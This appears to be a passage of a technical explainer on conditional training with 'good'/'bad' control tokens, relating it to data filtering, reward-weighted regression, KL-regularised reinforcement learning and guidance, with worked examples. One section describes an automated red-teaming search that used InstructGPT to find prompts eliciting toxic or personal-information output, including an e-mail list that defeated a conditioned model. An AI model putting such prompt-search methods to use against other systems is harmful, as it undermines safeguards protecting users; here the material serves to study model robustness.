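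Finally, users have to sample from the model as the formula describes. Luo and colleagues tested with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If each reply in the company's archive were a single token, greedy decoding from the graded target would produce the curt answer every time. Raters accept that reply half the time, compared with 61% for proper samples from the target. Korbak and colleagues created another mismatch by blocking control tokens, so that a single "good" had to cover several sentences, whereas nearly every training sentence had its own token.

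### Why a low loss can hide a poor fit

The average loss weights each label's divergence by that label's frequency. If 1% of texts are labeled "good", a divergence of 2 from the "good" distribution adds only 0.02 to the average loss.

In the extreme case, the model ignores the label. If a hard threshold accepts 1% of the prior, this model produces rejected text 99% of the time after "good", and its divergence from the target for that label is ln 100, or 4.61. Its divergence for "bad" is about 0.01, because almost all text is "bad". The average, weighted by how often each label occurs, is 0.01 × 4.61 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.056 per text. A sentence of twenty tokens with an average loss of 3 per token has a total loss of 60, so ignoring the label would raise the loss by about 0.1%.

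With two labels, using them can reduce the training loss by at most ln 2, or 0.69, per labelled text. Learning spelling, grammar and facts can reduce it much more. This may be one reason the effect of a control token keeps growing late in training.

One remedy is to sample "good" and "bad" texts equally often. This leaves both conditional distributions unchanged and increases the extra loss from ignoring a hard label from 0.056 to 0.69. But it also shows the model the same rare texts many times, which makes memorisation more likely. It is easier to check for the problem by measuring the loss separately for each label on text that the model hasn't trained on.

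### The parallel with amortised inference

Statisticians use the same training scheme and call it amortised inference. Suppose an astronomer wants to estimate a star's mass from its brightness. She draws many masses from a prior, simulates a brightness for each, and trains a network to predict the distribution of masses given a brightness. The network can then immediately give an approximate posterior for any new star. The method is called "amortised" because the simulations are run once, in advance, and reused for every later estimate.

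In conditional training, the text corresponds to the mass, the label to the brightness, and the scoring function to the simulator. The astronomer's loss is also a forward KL averaged over observations, so her network will be least reliable for the kinds of stars the simulation rarely produced.

Without training, one can draw texts from the prior until one passes. At an acceptance mass of 0.01, each accepted text takes 100 drafts on average, and every draft must be scored. This gives exact samples from the target if the model of the prior is perfect. A trained network needs one draft and no scoring, but its output follows the target distribution only approximately.

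The parallel also explains the gap in the maths results. Each prompt has its own posterior, and the network has to infer the posterior for a new prompt from the prompts in its training data. It can transfer general habits, such as checking a calculation, more easily than the answer to a particular problem.

### Training on accepted text alone

An ordinary model can reach the target without a control token if the "bad" texts are filtered out before training. The remaining texts follow p(x | good), so maximum likelihood on them minimises KL(p(x | good), q), which is the "good" part of the conditional training loss. For a graded label, the filter keeps each text with probability p(good | x).

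Another method keeps every text and multiplies its loss by a weight w(x). The optimum is then proportional to p(x) · w(x), so it equals the target if the weight is the label likelihood. Reward-weighted regression does this with the weight exp(R/β), where R is the score and β is a constant that controls how much the score matters.

Filtering, weighting and control tokens therefore have the same target when they apply the same rule to the same unit of text, but they differ in what the network learns during training. Filtering with acceptance mass Z requires about 1/Z passes over the accepted text to fill the same training budget. A mild filter adds little repetition. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which trained models on 550 billion tokens, removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents to keep out hazardous biology and needed slightly more than one pass over the rest. At Z = 0.2, filtering would need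 about five passes.

With control tokens, the same parameters learn from both kinds of text, and the rejected text can teach the model what to avoid. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model, on varying amounts of toxic text. Before any correction, models trained on more toxic text were more toxic, but they had a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. Methods that reduce toxicity after pretraining, such as shifting a model's internal activations, then worked better on them for the same loss of general ability.

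*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models became easier to train to refuse questions about a subject after a filter had removed individual tokens on it, whereas removing whole documents left models harder to control. The paper's explanation is that a model trained on token-filtered data only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxicity is harder, since toxic text uses words that also occur in harmless text. Sharing parameters may therefore help with toxic text but be unnecessary for text on a filtered subject.

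### The 2023 comparison

Korbak and colleagues compared these routes on toxicity, personal information and Python style. Besides plain next-token training, they tested five objectives:

- Conditional training with "good" and "bad" tokens.
- Filtering, which discarded documents with a poor average score and repeated the others to fill the token budget.
- Unlikelihood training, which treats acceptable segments in the ordinary way but lowers the probability of each token in unacceptable ones.
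- Reward-weighted regression.
- Advantage-weighted regression, which weights a segment by how far its score exceeds the score that the model itself predicted.

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of generated text by a factor of 13, from 0.0141 with plain training to 0.0011. It also improved the worst samples. Conditional training had the best scores on toxicity and personal information, and filtering had the best on Python style.

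Conditional training was the only objective on the frontier for all three aims, meaning that no other objective beat it on both the score and the divergence from GPT-3. On toxicity, it was the best of the five objectives on both measures. Filtering diverged the most from GPT-3 on personal information and Python.

However, the filter and the tokens had different targets. The filter averaged scores over a whole document, while the tokens applied to single segments. Suppose a document has nine harmless sentences and one with a toxicity of 0.31. The filter removes all ten, while conditional training marks nine of them "good". If every sentence instead has a toxicity of 0.0007, the filter keeps the document because its cut-off was 0.00078, but conditional training marks every sentence "bad" because its cut-off was 0.00056. For personal information, the filter accepted documents averaging up to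 about one detected item per 3,500 characters, but a "good" sentence could not contain any. Conditional training's better result on personal information may therefore come from a stricter rule as well as from the tokens.

The two weighted objectives improved the scores only slightly, largely because of their settings. For toxicity, β was 1 and the score ran from 0 to −1, so even the most toxic sentence kept a weight of exp(−1), or 37%. For personal information, reward-weighted regression used a β of 10, so a sentence with one detected item per 50 characters kept 99.8% of its weight. These targets were close to the unfiltered corpus, and a model that fit them perfectly would still have scored poorly.

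Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by finetuning the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The table gives average test scores.

| Objective | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
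| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Reward-weighted regression's low score of 58.2 may have little to do with its objective. The model trained in batches of 1,024, compared with 64 for plain training, so it received a sixteenth as many updates. On the personal information task, where both used batches of 64, reward-weighted regression lost only two points.

Conditional training did slightly better than plain training at predicting the last word of a passage. All the feedback objectives, including conditional training, did worse than plain training at writing working Python programs, and only filtering matched it when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training also made the generated text somewhat less varied, but none of the objectives led to severe repetition.

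#### Adversarial prompts

Korbak and colleagues then used InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, to search for prompts that would elicit bad output. In each of ten rounds, they gave it four prompts, favoring those that had worked best so far, and it wrote 20 new ones. Each target model produced 512 completions per prompt, and the researchers ran the search ten times for each model and aim.

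Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust objectives. On toxicity and personal information, conditional training's average score stayed up to ten times lower than that of plain training. Unlikelihood was the most robust on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. Scores for every objective were still rising after ten rounds.

Results are less favourable for the most effective single prompts. On toxicity, the best prompt against the plain model had an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the best against the conditional model. On personal information, the conditional model did worse, with 0.058 compared with 0.036 for the plain model. The prompt that reached 0.058 was a list of e-mail addresses, which the conditional model apparently continued despite the "good" token in front. A low average doesn't guarantee a good worst case, and such lists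 hardly ever followed a "good" token in training.

#### Pretraining against finetuning

To compare labels used from the start with labels added later, Korbak and colleagues tried all five objectives as finetuning methods. No finetuned model scored as well as conditional training from the start on any of the three aims. The gaps on toxicity and personal information were large and grew when finetuning started later. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because it wasn't competitive with the other finetuning methods.

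The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the shorter finetuning run. The run must have used about 330 million tokens, because the paper's figures use that number and it is a tenth of the training set.

### What a remaining score can reveal

Under the exact toxicity target, no "good" sentence would have a score above 0.00056. The conditional model's average of 0.0011 is about twice that, which suggests it hadn't reached the target. Some of the excess could come from the test, because the classifier scored whole samples of up to 128 tokens, and several sentences that pass separately may get a higher score together. The sampling settings also changed the distribution, in a direction that is hard to predict.

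An average also can't show what kind of error remains. The average toxicity score would be about 0.001 if one sample in a thousand were highly toxic and the others scored near zero. It would be the same if every sample scored 0.001, but then no reader would notice anything wrong.

The share of samples that break the rule sets a lower limit on the approximation error. If a model puts a share δ of its probability on text that the target excludes, then:

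KL(target, model) ≥ ln [1 / (1 − δ)]

For δ = 5%, the forward KL is at least 0.051. It could be much larger, because the model may also assign the wrong relative probabilities to acceptable texts. For example, a model that always writes the same polite sentence has δ = 0 but is still very far from the target.

The divergence from GPT-3 doesn't measure how well a model fits the target distribution. GPT-3's samples include text that the scoring functions would reject, such as sentences with people's names. A model that matched a hard target exactly would give such a sentence zero probability after the "good" token, so its divergence from GPT-3 would be infinite. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours models trained like GPT-3, without any constraints. It is useful for detecting a general loss of ability, but a lower divergence can mean a worse fit to the target.

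A more direct test would compare models by their loss on new text that passed the scoring function, prefixed with the "good" token. H would still be unknown, but on a small artificial corpus with a known distribution, one could calculate the divergence exactly.

### Larger and later studies

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reused the toxicity test of Korbak and colleagues, with the same classifier and sampling settings, on a model trained with information about each text's source. Putting Wikipedia's web address in the prompt made the output less toxic. The address also reduced toxicity in an ordinary model, which must have learned from addresses in normal text, but the effect was larger in the model trained with source information. Because the label here is a source, the study supports the general mechanism but provides no evidence about "good" and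 "bad" tokens in particular.

Maini and colleagues found that 1.7-billion-parameter models trained only on the safest text complied with harmful requests more often than those trained on raw text, after both were finetuned on harmless maths data. Harmful requests succeeded 43.8% of the time with the filtered model and 38.8% with the raw-text model. Adding rewritten versions of unsafe text to the training data lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral-education texts lowered it to 20.0%.

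*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found the same pattern before any finetuning. Under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. This is consistent with the formal result, because the tests use harmful prompts, and a corpus without harmful text has no examples of how a safe text continues after one. The target for such a prompt is undefined, so the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises. In the same study, introducing the whole set of measures earlier made safe and unsafe text easier to tell apart from a model's internal activations, particularly when the measures included the tag.

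In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. More training on a corpus filtered more strictly for quality and safety left its average safety score almost unchanged, at 77.0 compared with 76.9. The score rose to 85.0 when a stronger model compared several candidate continuations, including rewritten ones, and the Llama model trained on the one it judged best. Training on the rewrites without a judge did about as well. A form of preference training with 16 of the model's own continuations per prompt raised the score to 91.1.

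The largest gains in both projects came from text that wasn't in the original corpus, which filters and control tokens could not have supplied by reweighting.

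## How the target compares with those of reinforcement learning and guidance

Developers usually tune chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model generates text, and a reward model scores it after being trained on people's choices between two texts. Training raises this score minus a penalty for departing from the reference model, which is the language model before this training. This procedure uses no control tokens, but for the right reward it has the same target distribution as conditional training.

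### The optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning

Let p be the reference model, q the model in training and r(x) the reward of a text. Training maximises:

J(q) = Σ q(x) · r(x) − β · KL(q, p)

If β is zero, the best model writes only the text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, though nobody would want a model that can write only one text.

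To find the optimum for a positive β, define a distribution that multiplies each text's prior probability by an exponential of its reward:

p_β(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z_β

Z_β is the sum of the numerators over all texts. Substituting p_β into the definition of KL gives:

KL(q, p_β) = KL(q, p) − (1/β) · Σ q(x) · r(x) + ln Z_β

Multiplying by β and rearranging:

J(q) = β · ln Z_β − β · KL(q, p_β)

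The first term doesn't depend on q, and the KL is zero only when q equals p_β. The optimum is therefore p_β.

If the reward is the logarithm of the label likelihood, r(x) = ln p(good | x), and β is 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm and p_β becomes p(x) · p(good | x) / Z, which is the target of conditional training. Conditional training often takes its prior p(x) from a corpus and reinforcement learning from an existing model, so the targets coincide only if both methods use the same prior.

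For any other β, the same reward gives p(x) · p(good | x)^(1/β), normalised. In the company's archive of replies to angry customers, this has the following effect:

| β | Insult | Curt answer | Polite answer | Warm apology | Share raters would approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update (the archive) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.285 | 0.383 | 0.242 | 0.090 | 50% |
| 1 (conditional training) | 0.135 | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.135 | 61% |
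| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.332 | 0.425 | 0.221 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.243 | 0.753 | 95% |

Setting β to 0.5 squares the likelihoods, which gives the same result as requiring the second rater's approval did earlier. Setting it to 0.1 amounts to requiring ten approvals out of ten. As β approaches zero, the probability of the apology approaches one.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley conclude that reward maximisation is the wrong way to think about this kind of training. Maximising reward without the KL term ruins the model. Generative Distributional Control, a method that minimises the forward KL to a chosen target, isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning but gets comparable results, so they credit the method's success to the target distribution. Their view also separates choosing a target that doesn't express what people want from failing to reach the target.

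They acknowledge that the Bayesian view leaves some observations unexplained. In one set of experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the reference model. The formula for p_β predicts this if rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The target's average reward is then higher than the reference model's by σ²/β, and its KL from the reference model is σ²/(2β²), so the gain in reward is σ · √(2 · KL). This is at best a partial explanation, because a model trained toward the target for one value of β need not pass through the targets for larger values along the way.

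### Same target, different training

The last formula for J(q) shows that reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL to its target, while conditional training minimises the forward KL. They differ because of the data available to each method. Minimising the forward KL requires samples from the target, which conditional training gets from the "good" texts in a labelled corpus. Reinforcement learning has only the model's own outputs and their scores, which are enough to minimise the reverse KL.

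*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) tries to get some of the benefit of forward KL during reinforcement learning. For a group of answers to the same prompt, the method calculates how probable each answer should be given its reward, compares this with the model's probabilities, and adds the mismatch to the loss.

Conditional training uses a fixed corpus and reinforcement learning uses the model's own output, so they correct different mistakes. If a model writes an insult after "good", conditional training doesn't use that output, so it can lower the insult's probability only by raising that of other text. Reinforcement learning generates the insult, scores it and lowers its probability directly. But it can't learn from a kind of good text that the model has stopped producing, even though a fixed corpus would still contain it.

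With hard labels, training can't minimise the reverse KL to the target, because it is infinite whenever the model gives rejected text any probability. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) shows that if the reward is instead 1 for accepted text and 0 for the rest, rejected text keeps part of its probability at every β, and p_β approaches the hard target only as β approaches zero. For the company's threshold, with Z = 0.2, 40% of replies are acceptable at the optimum when β = 1, and 97% when β = 0.2.

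The same β can therefore produce very different shares of acceptable output in different models. Dymetman calculates that getting 90% acceptable output requires a β of about 0.23 if 10% of the reference model's outputs are acceptable, and 0.45 if half are. Dymetman recommends choosing the desired share and calculating β from it.

#### What an imperfect model learns

Dymetman also built an example small enough to calculate exactly. A text consists of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is acceptable if the last token equals the first. About 35% of texts sampled from the prior are acceptable. The trained model chooses the third token based only on the second, so it can follow the rule reliably only if the second token identifies the first. The simplest way to ensure this is to repeat the same token three times.

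Of the models of this kind, the one with the lowest forward KL to the hard target produces acceptable text only 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning produces acceptable text much more often, but with less variety. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The hard target gives about 49% to the six acceptable texts that aren't just one token repeated, while the model trained with reinforcement learning gives them at most about 3% at either value of β.

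Dymetman treats the forward-KL result as the better approximation, and it is closer to the target on every measure in the study. But a user who asks that model for acceptable text gets unacceptable text 61% of the time. If a network can't represent the scoring rule, conditional training may lead it to produce varied output that often breaks the rule, while reinforcement learning with a small β may lead it to produce only one safe answer.

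Kruszewski and colleagues fitted a model to their filtered target using α-divergences, a family of measures that runs between the two directions of KL divergence. This let them trade how often the model's proofs are correct against how many of the possible proofs it can still find. On a benchmark of theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, their method had better coverage than all earlier methods.

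A loss of variety can come from the target itself, not only from the direction of KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual contrast between covering a target and concentrating on part of it doesn't transfer simply to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the penalty also helps determine the target. They found that, with a penalty in either direction, the target tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak or when all correct answers earn the same reward.

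With the company's archive, a model that fit the target exactly at β = 0.1 would send the apology 75% of the time. If the polite answer and the apology earn equal rewards, the polite answer stays three times as common as the apology at every β, as it does under the hard threshold. So even a perfect fit to either target would not make unusual good answers more common relative to standard ones.

Finetuning on examples, which minimizes forward KL, can also preserve old abilities less well than reinforcement learning, even though forward KL favours covering the whole target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains why. When a model learns a new task from examples, minimizing forward KL spreads the model's distribution to cover them and takes probability away from what it could do before. Reinforcement learning can shift the outputs that are already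 near the new task and leave the rest alone. This difference matters more for control tokens added in finetuning than for tokens used from the start, because pretraining keeps the old text in the data.

### Training towards the posterior with a reward model

*BRAIN* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) combines the forward KL of conditional training with a reward model. Its target is the distribution of answers given that the answer is good, with an existing finetuned model as the prior. The trained model learns only this distribution and produces it by default, without a control token.

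No samples from this target are available, so the method draws 32 answers per prompt from a recent version of the model and weights them. Each answer's weight is its label likelihood, corrected for any difference between the prior and the model that generated it. The weights for each prompt are scaled to add up to 1, so only ratios of label likelihoods matter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices, the ratio for two answers is exp(Δr/β), where Δr is their difference in reward and β is a constant. The posterior is then exactly the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning with the same β.

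These weights are all positive, so using them alone would raise the probability of every sampled answer, including the bad ones. Pandey and colleagues therefore subtract from each weight the share that the model currently gives that answer within the group. Suppose the group consists of an insult and a polite answer drawn from the company's archive, and the model still matches the archive. The likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.8 give target shares of 11% and 89%, while the model's shares are 50% each. The final weights are −0.39 and +0.39, so training makes the insult less likely and the polite answer more likely.

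After training on conversations with this subtraction, the reward model scored the method's answers higher than the reference answers 95.4% of the time, compared with 58.3% without it. A separate language model acting as judge chose the method's answers 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the other methods. On summaries of Reddit posts, the judge's figures were 65% and 61%. The target and the direction of KL were the same with and without the subtraction, so they don't determine how well training works. Pandey and colleagues attribute the earlier failures of such methods to noisy estimates of the gradient, the direction in which training should adjust the network.

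The target in the experiments was probably a stronger update than the one in the formula. Pandey and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer, whereas Bayes' rule requires their sum. If they averaged throughout, the best fit for answers of L tokens is proportional to p(x) · exp(L · r(x)/β), as if β were L times smaller.

### When a reward update is a Bayesian update

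The optimum p_β looks like a posterior for any reward. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, asks when it literally is one. Ortega requires a single, fixed joint distribution over contexts, texts and labels, under which the optimum for each context equals the distribution of texts given the label. For a prompt and a complete answer x, the reward must then have this form:

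r(x) = β · ln [p(good | x, prompt) / p(good | prompt)] + c(prompt)

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between text and label, ln [p(x | good, prompt) / p(x | prompt)], which measures how much learning the label changes the text's probability. In the archive, it is −1.31 for the insult, 0.30 for the curt answer, 0.77 for the polite answer and 0.99 for the apology. The logarithms of the label likelihoods, in the same order, are −2.30, −0.69, −0.22 and 0. Each is lower by 0.99, which is −ln Z, a constant that doesn't affect the optimum.

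Mutual information is also symmetric. Knowing that the label is "good" makes the apology 2.7 times as likely, and knowing that the reply is the apology raises the probability of "good" by the same factor. Ortega shows that if both updates use a single measure of value, the rewards for one constrain the rewards for the other.

The baseline c(prompt) can be any number that doesn't depend on the answer. Comparing the model's behaviour before and after the update could therefore show how much higher the reward is for one answer than for another to the same prompt, but not whether the answers to one prompt are better than those to another. With control tokens, the labels contain this information because each prompt has its own acceptance mass, which might be 0.9 for a request for a recipe and 0.01 for a difficult proof.

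Ortega's condition is strict, but one can meet it for any reward with an upper limit by inventing a suitable label. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance*, a blog post, describes the construction as hypothetical rejection sampling. With a maximum reward of r_max, the label likelihood is:

p(good | x) = exp([r(x) − r_max] / β)

Subtracting the maximum keeps the likelihood at or below 1, and the constant cancels out of the target. But each β defines a different labelling rule. If the reward is a rating from one to five stars, a four-star text gets the label "good" 37% of the time at β = 1 and 14% of the time at β = 0.5. Changing β therefore changes the event being conditioned on, even if the ratings stay the same.

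The acceptance mass of the invented label also changes with β. For the archive, it falls from 0.37 at β = 1 to 0.066 at β = 0.1, so the largest factor by which any reply's probability can increase rises from 2.7 to 15. If the reward has no upper limit, there may be no such bound.

Reinforcement learning with bounded rewards can therefore always be interpreted as Bayesian inference, but this interpretation is less informative than it is for control tokens, whose label likelihoods are measurable frequencies. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually tune β until the results look good, so they choose the evidence after seeing its effect.

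### Strengthening the condition

A user who finds the graded target too lenient can strengthen the condition without using reinforcement learning. One method, classifier-free guidance, comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. It requires a network that can make predictions both with and without a condition. At each step, guidance starts from the prediction without the condition and adds w times the difference that the condition makes. With w = 1, this is ordinary conditioning. A larger w exaggerates the effect of the condition. For whole texts, the equivalent operation is:

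p(x) · [p(x | good) / p(x)]^w ∝ p(x) · p(good | x)^w

The weight w has the same role as 1/β, so w = 2 gives the archive the distribution in the β = 0.5 row above. The user can choose w separately for each sample, whereas changing β in reinforcement learning requires another training run.

The company could also repeat the conditioning. It would sample replies from its trained model conditioned on "good", have new raters label them, and train again with those replies as the prior. If every round reaches its target exactly, n rounds raise the label likelihood to the power n. Luo and colleagues used repeated rounds for verbal feedback on a similar principle.

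In theory, neither method has any effect on a hard label, because raising 0 or 1 to a positive power leaves it unchanged. In practice, a network rarely learns the label perfectly. Suppose a threshold accepts 20% of the prior, but the trained model still breaks the rule in 5% of its samples after "good", with its errors spread evenly over rejected text. Guidance at w = 2 would reduce this to 0.07%, but it would also amplify the network's mistakes about acceptable text. If the model wrongly makes one polite phrase twice as common relative to another, w = 2 makes it four times as common.

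### Guidance one token at a time

Language models generate one token at a time, so they can't apply the whole-text formula directly. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) gives the usual rule for them, which an earlier group adapted from diffusion models:

ln p̂(next) = ln p(next | text so far) + w · [ln p(next | text so far, good) − ln p(next | text so far)]

In that study, the condition is a prompt instead of a control token. After normalising, this rule multiplies each token's probability by a power of p(good | text so far and next token), which is the label likelihood averaged over all possible continuations. The whole-text target requires raising the label likelihood of each finished text to the power w before averaging over the continuations.

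The difference matters even for hard labels. In the earlier two-word example, the second word must be "a", which follows "in" 10% of the time and "on" 90% of the time. The target gives "in a" a probability of 10%, and raising the hard label's likelihood to a power doesn't change this. But guidance at w = 2 weights the first words by 0.5 × 0.1² and 0.5 × 0.9², so "in a" gets only 1.2%. Token-by-token guidance therefore favours beginnings that are likely to lead to acceptable texts, at the expense of acceptable texts whose beginnings are less likely to do so.

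Guidance can also select a token that fits the condition but hardly fits the sentence. To prevent this, *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* excludes tokens to which the normally prompted model assigns low probability. This departs further from the probabilistic interpretation, but it worked well in the paper's tests. Theories of guidance for diffusion models don't settle such questions either. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026) notes that they rely on an equation for removing noise with no counterpart in models that generate token by token.

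Generating several texts in parallel and estimating how each will turn out can bring the results closer to the whole-text target. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) do this in *Agentic Monte Carlo* for AI agents whose internal workings they can't access. A separate network predicts the future reward of each unfinished attempt, and at intervals the program drops attempts with low predicted rewards and copies those with high ones. If the predictions are exact, the resulting sample approaches p_β as the number of attempts grows. The method beat prompting in simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, and with enough attempts it also beat reinforcement learning with GRPO.

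These results are weaker evidence about the posterior than about search. Hwang and colleagues trained the network to predict the average future reward, but the exact method requires the logarithm of an average of exponentials. They also mention that their experiments may keep only the best attempt, which is not a random sample from the target.

### When reweighting improves performance

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove that reweighting of this kind can't reduce the expected reward under certain conditions. They consider a system that takes a series of actions. Its policy is the probability of each action in each state. An action's advantage is the total reward that follows it on average, minus the average for that state. The new policy is:

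new policy(action | state) ∝ old policy(action | state) · f(advantage)

The theorem requires f to be bounded, non-negative and non-decreasing in the advantage. The new policy's expected total reward is then at least as high as the old policy's. The proof starts with a single state. Since f gives better actions at least as much weight as worse ones, reweighting the actions there and then returning to the old policy can't lower the expected reward. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, if switching to the new policy for one step never lowers expected reward in any state, switching permanently doesn't either.

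A single text has no later steps, so the theorem implies that "good" texts have at least as high an average reward as texts from the prior, provided that the label likelihood never falls as the true reward rises. A politeness label meets this condition if the reward depends only on politeness, but it might not if the reward is usefulness.

If f satisfies the conditions, so does f^w for any weight w above zero. Every such weight therefore yields a policy at least as good as the old one. The average reward also never falls as w increases when the system produces a single text, but this isn't guaranteed for a series of actions, because the advantages are calculated as if the system will follow the old policy afterwards.

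Frans and colleagues tested the idea in simulated robotics and navigation. In one set of experiments, they labelled an action as good if its estimated advantage was at least zero, and hid the label in 10% of the training examples so that the same network also learned the unconditional policy. Guidance had the best or joint-best average success rate on 13 of 17 tasks. On one task that required placing a square object, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 16% for the best alternative. It did worse than other methods on some tasks, including a large maze, where it succeeded 75% of the time and the best method succeeded 98% of the time.

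In another set, the condition was a goal for the system to reach, and the network learned which actions had preceded reaching it. Here the likelihood is graded, since some actions make success more probable than others, so under the theorem a larger w can have a real effect. Raising w from 1 to 3 increased success in a giant maze from 4% to 30%, and in a task with camera images and a single cube from 13% to 37%. With two cubes, however, success fell from 10% to 7%, and on some tasks performance declined when w was too high, probably because the actions had moved too far from the training data.

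Positive advantages are marked with a hard label, so w should have made no difference, but Frans and colleagues found that changing it could improve performance. Either imperfect learning of the label or step-by-step guidance could produce this effect. Frans and colleagues also found that under strong guidance, one network shared between the conditional and unconditional policies generally worked better than two separate networks. The theorem doesn't cover either finding because it assumes true advantages and exact sampling from the reweighted policy.

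## A label on each segment, and the influence of the prompt

So far, each text has had a single label. Korbak and colleagues label every sentence or line, which makes a request for "good" text ambiguous. Korbak describes conditional training as imitating internet text "conditioned on alignment scores", which could refer to documents in which every segment is good, or to text that a model writes one segment at a time with a "good" token before each. With a hard threshold and a perfect model, both distributions contain the same texts but with different probabilities.

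### All labels at once, or one at a time

Let x₁, x₂, … xₙ be the segments of a document, and suppose the scoring function judges each segment on its own. The chance that the next segment passes, given the text so far, is:

aₜ = p(goodₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A model that receives a new "good" token before each segment draws that segment from the target for the segment alone. The probability of the whole document is the product of these steps:

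tokens inserted: [p(x₁) · p(good | x₁) / a₁] · [p(x₂ | x₁) · p(good | x₂) / a₂] · …

Conditioning on all the labels gives the same numerators, but divides only once, by the probability Z that a whole document from the prior passes:

all labels good: p(x₁) · p(good | x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(good | x₂) · … / Z

The second expression equals the first multiplied by a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ / Z. Conditioning on all the labels therefore favours documents in which each next segment was likely to pass. Inserting the tokens cancels this preference by dividing by aₜ at every step. For a single segment, the factor that goes missing is:

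p(all later segments good | text up to and including xₜ) / p(all later segments good | text before xₜ, goodₜ)

Suppose a company's support staff write two-sentence replies. Half open with "Thank you for waiting" and half with "As I have already explained". Both openings get the label "good". The second sentence is good 90% of the time after the thanks, but 10% of the time after the reproach.

| Opening, followed by a good sentence | Prior | Both labels good | "Good" inserted twice |
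|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for waiting" | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "As I have already explained" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Among the archive's replies with two "good" labels, 90% start with thanks. A model that receives the tokens one by one generates the opening after only the first token. Thanks and reproach satisfy that token equally well, and the model produces each half the time. If it opens with a reproach, the second token then leads it to produce one of the polite continuations that rarely follow a reproach.

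The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of two-word phrases, with sentences in place of words. Conditional training avoids the error within a segment, because each segment gets its label only once it is finished, but it does not avoid the error between segments. The limit of 1/Z on how many times likelier a text can become also no longer applies to the whole document. In the example, Z is 0.5, so conditioning on both labels can at most double a reply's probability, but inserting the tokens makes the reproachful replies ten times as common.

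Conditioning on all the labels and inserting the tokens give the same result if the chance that the next segment passes is the same whatever came before. Otherwise, small differences in that chance add up in long documents. Suppose two openings are equally common, and each later sentence passes 99% of the time after the first opening and 90% of the time after the second. Conditioning on all the labels selects the first opening 70% of the time if nine sentences follow, and 99% of the time if 49 follow. Inserting the tokens selects it 50% of the time in both cases.

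In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for any language model combined with scores for partial texts. Their "prefix-only" target multiplies the model's probabilities and the scores up to the current point. Their "lookahead" target also multiplies by a term for everything that could follow, and only this target gives each beginning the share it has among finished texts. If the scores are label likelihoods, that term is the probability that all later segments will be good.

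Markovic-Voronov and colleagues estimate this term by sampling continuations, which takes a lot of computation. Their algorithm therefore builds several candidate texts using prefix-only targets, and applies the lookahead only when it revises duplicate candidates with low scores. With Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 78.4% on the MATH500 benchmark and 87.8% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, and outperformed reinforcement learning with GRPO. These gains come from the whole procedure, including the use of several candidates, so they don't measure the value of looking ahead.

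A model trained on control tokens also predicts them, which allows a correction that takes less computation. The probability it gives to "good" before each segment, divided by the total probability of the two tokens, is an estimate of aₜ. One can generate many documents with inserted tokens, multiply these estimates along each document, and pick one document at random with probability proportional to its product. For the two-sentence replies, the products are proportional to 0.9 and 0.1, which restores the 90% share of thanks if there are enough candidates.

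### One label for the whole document

Another solution is to label a document "good" only if all of its segments pass, and to put that label in a single token at the start. In the corpus, 90% of the "good" replies then open with thanks. A model that fits the corpus will reproduce that share without calculating anything about the future.

The earlier rule for single tokens also holds for sentences, so the probability of the thanks is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* shows that the chance of passing, averaged over all possible next steps, always equals the current chance, here (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. The new probabilities therefore still add up to one.

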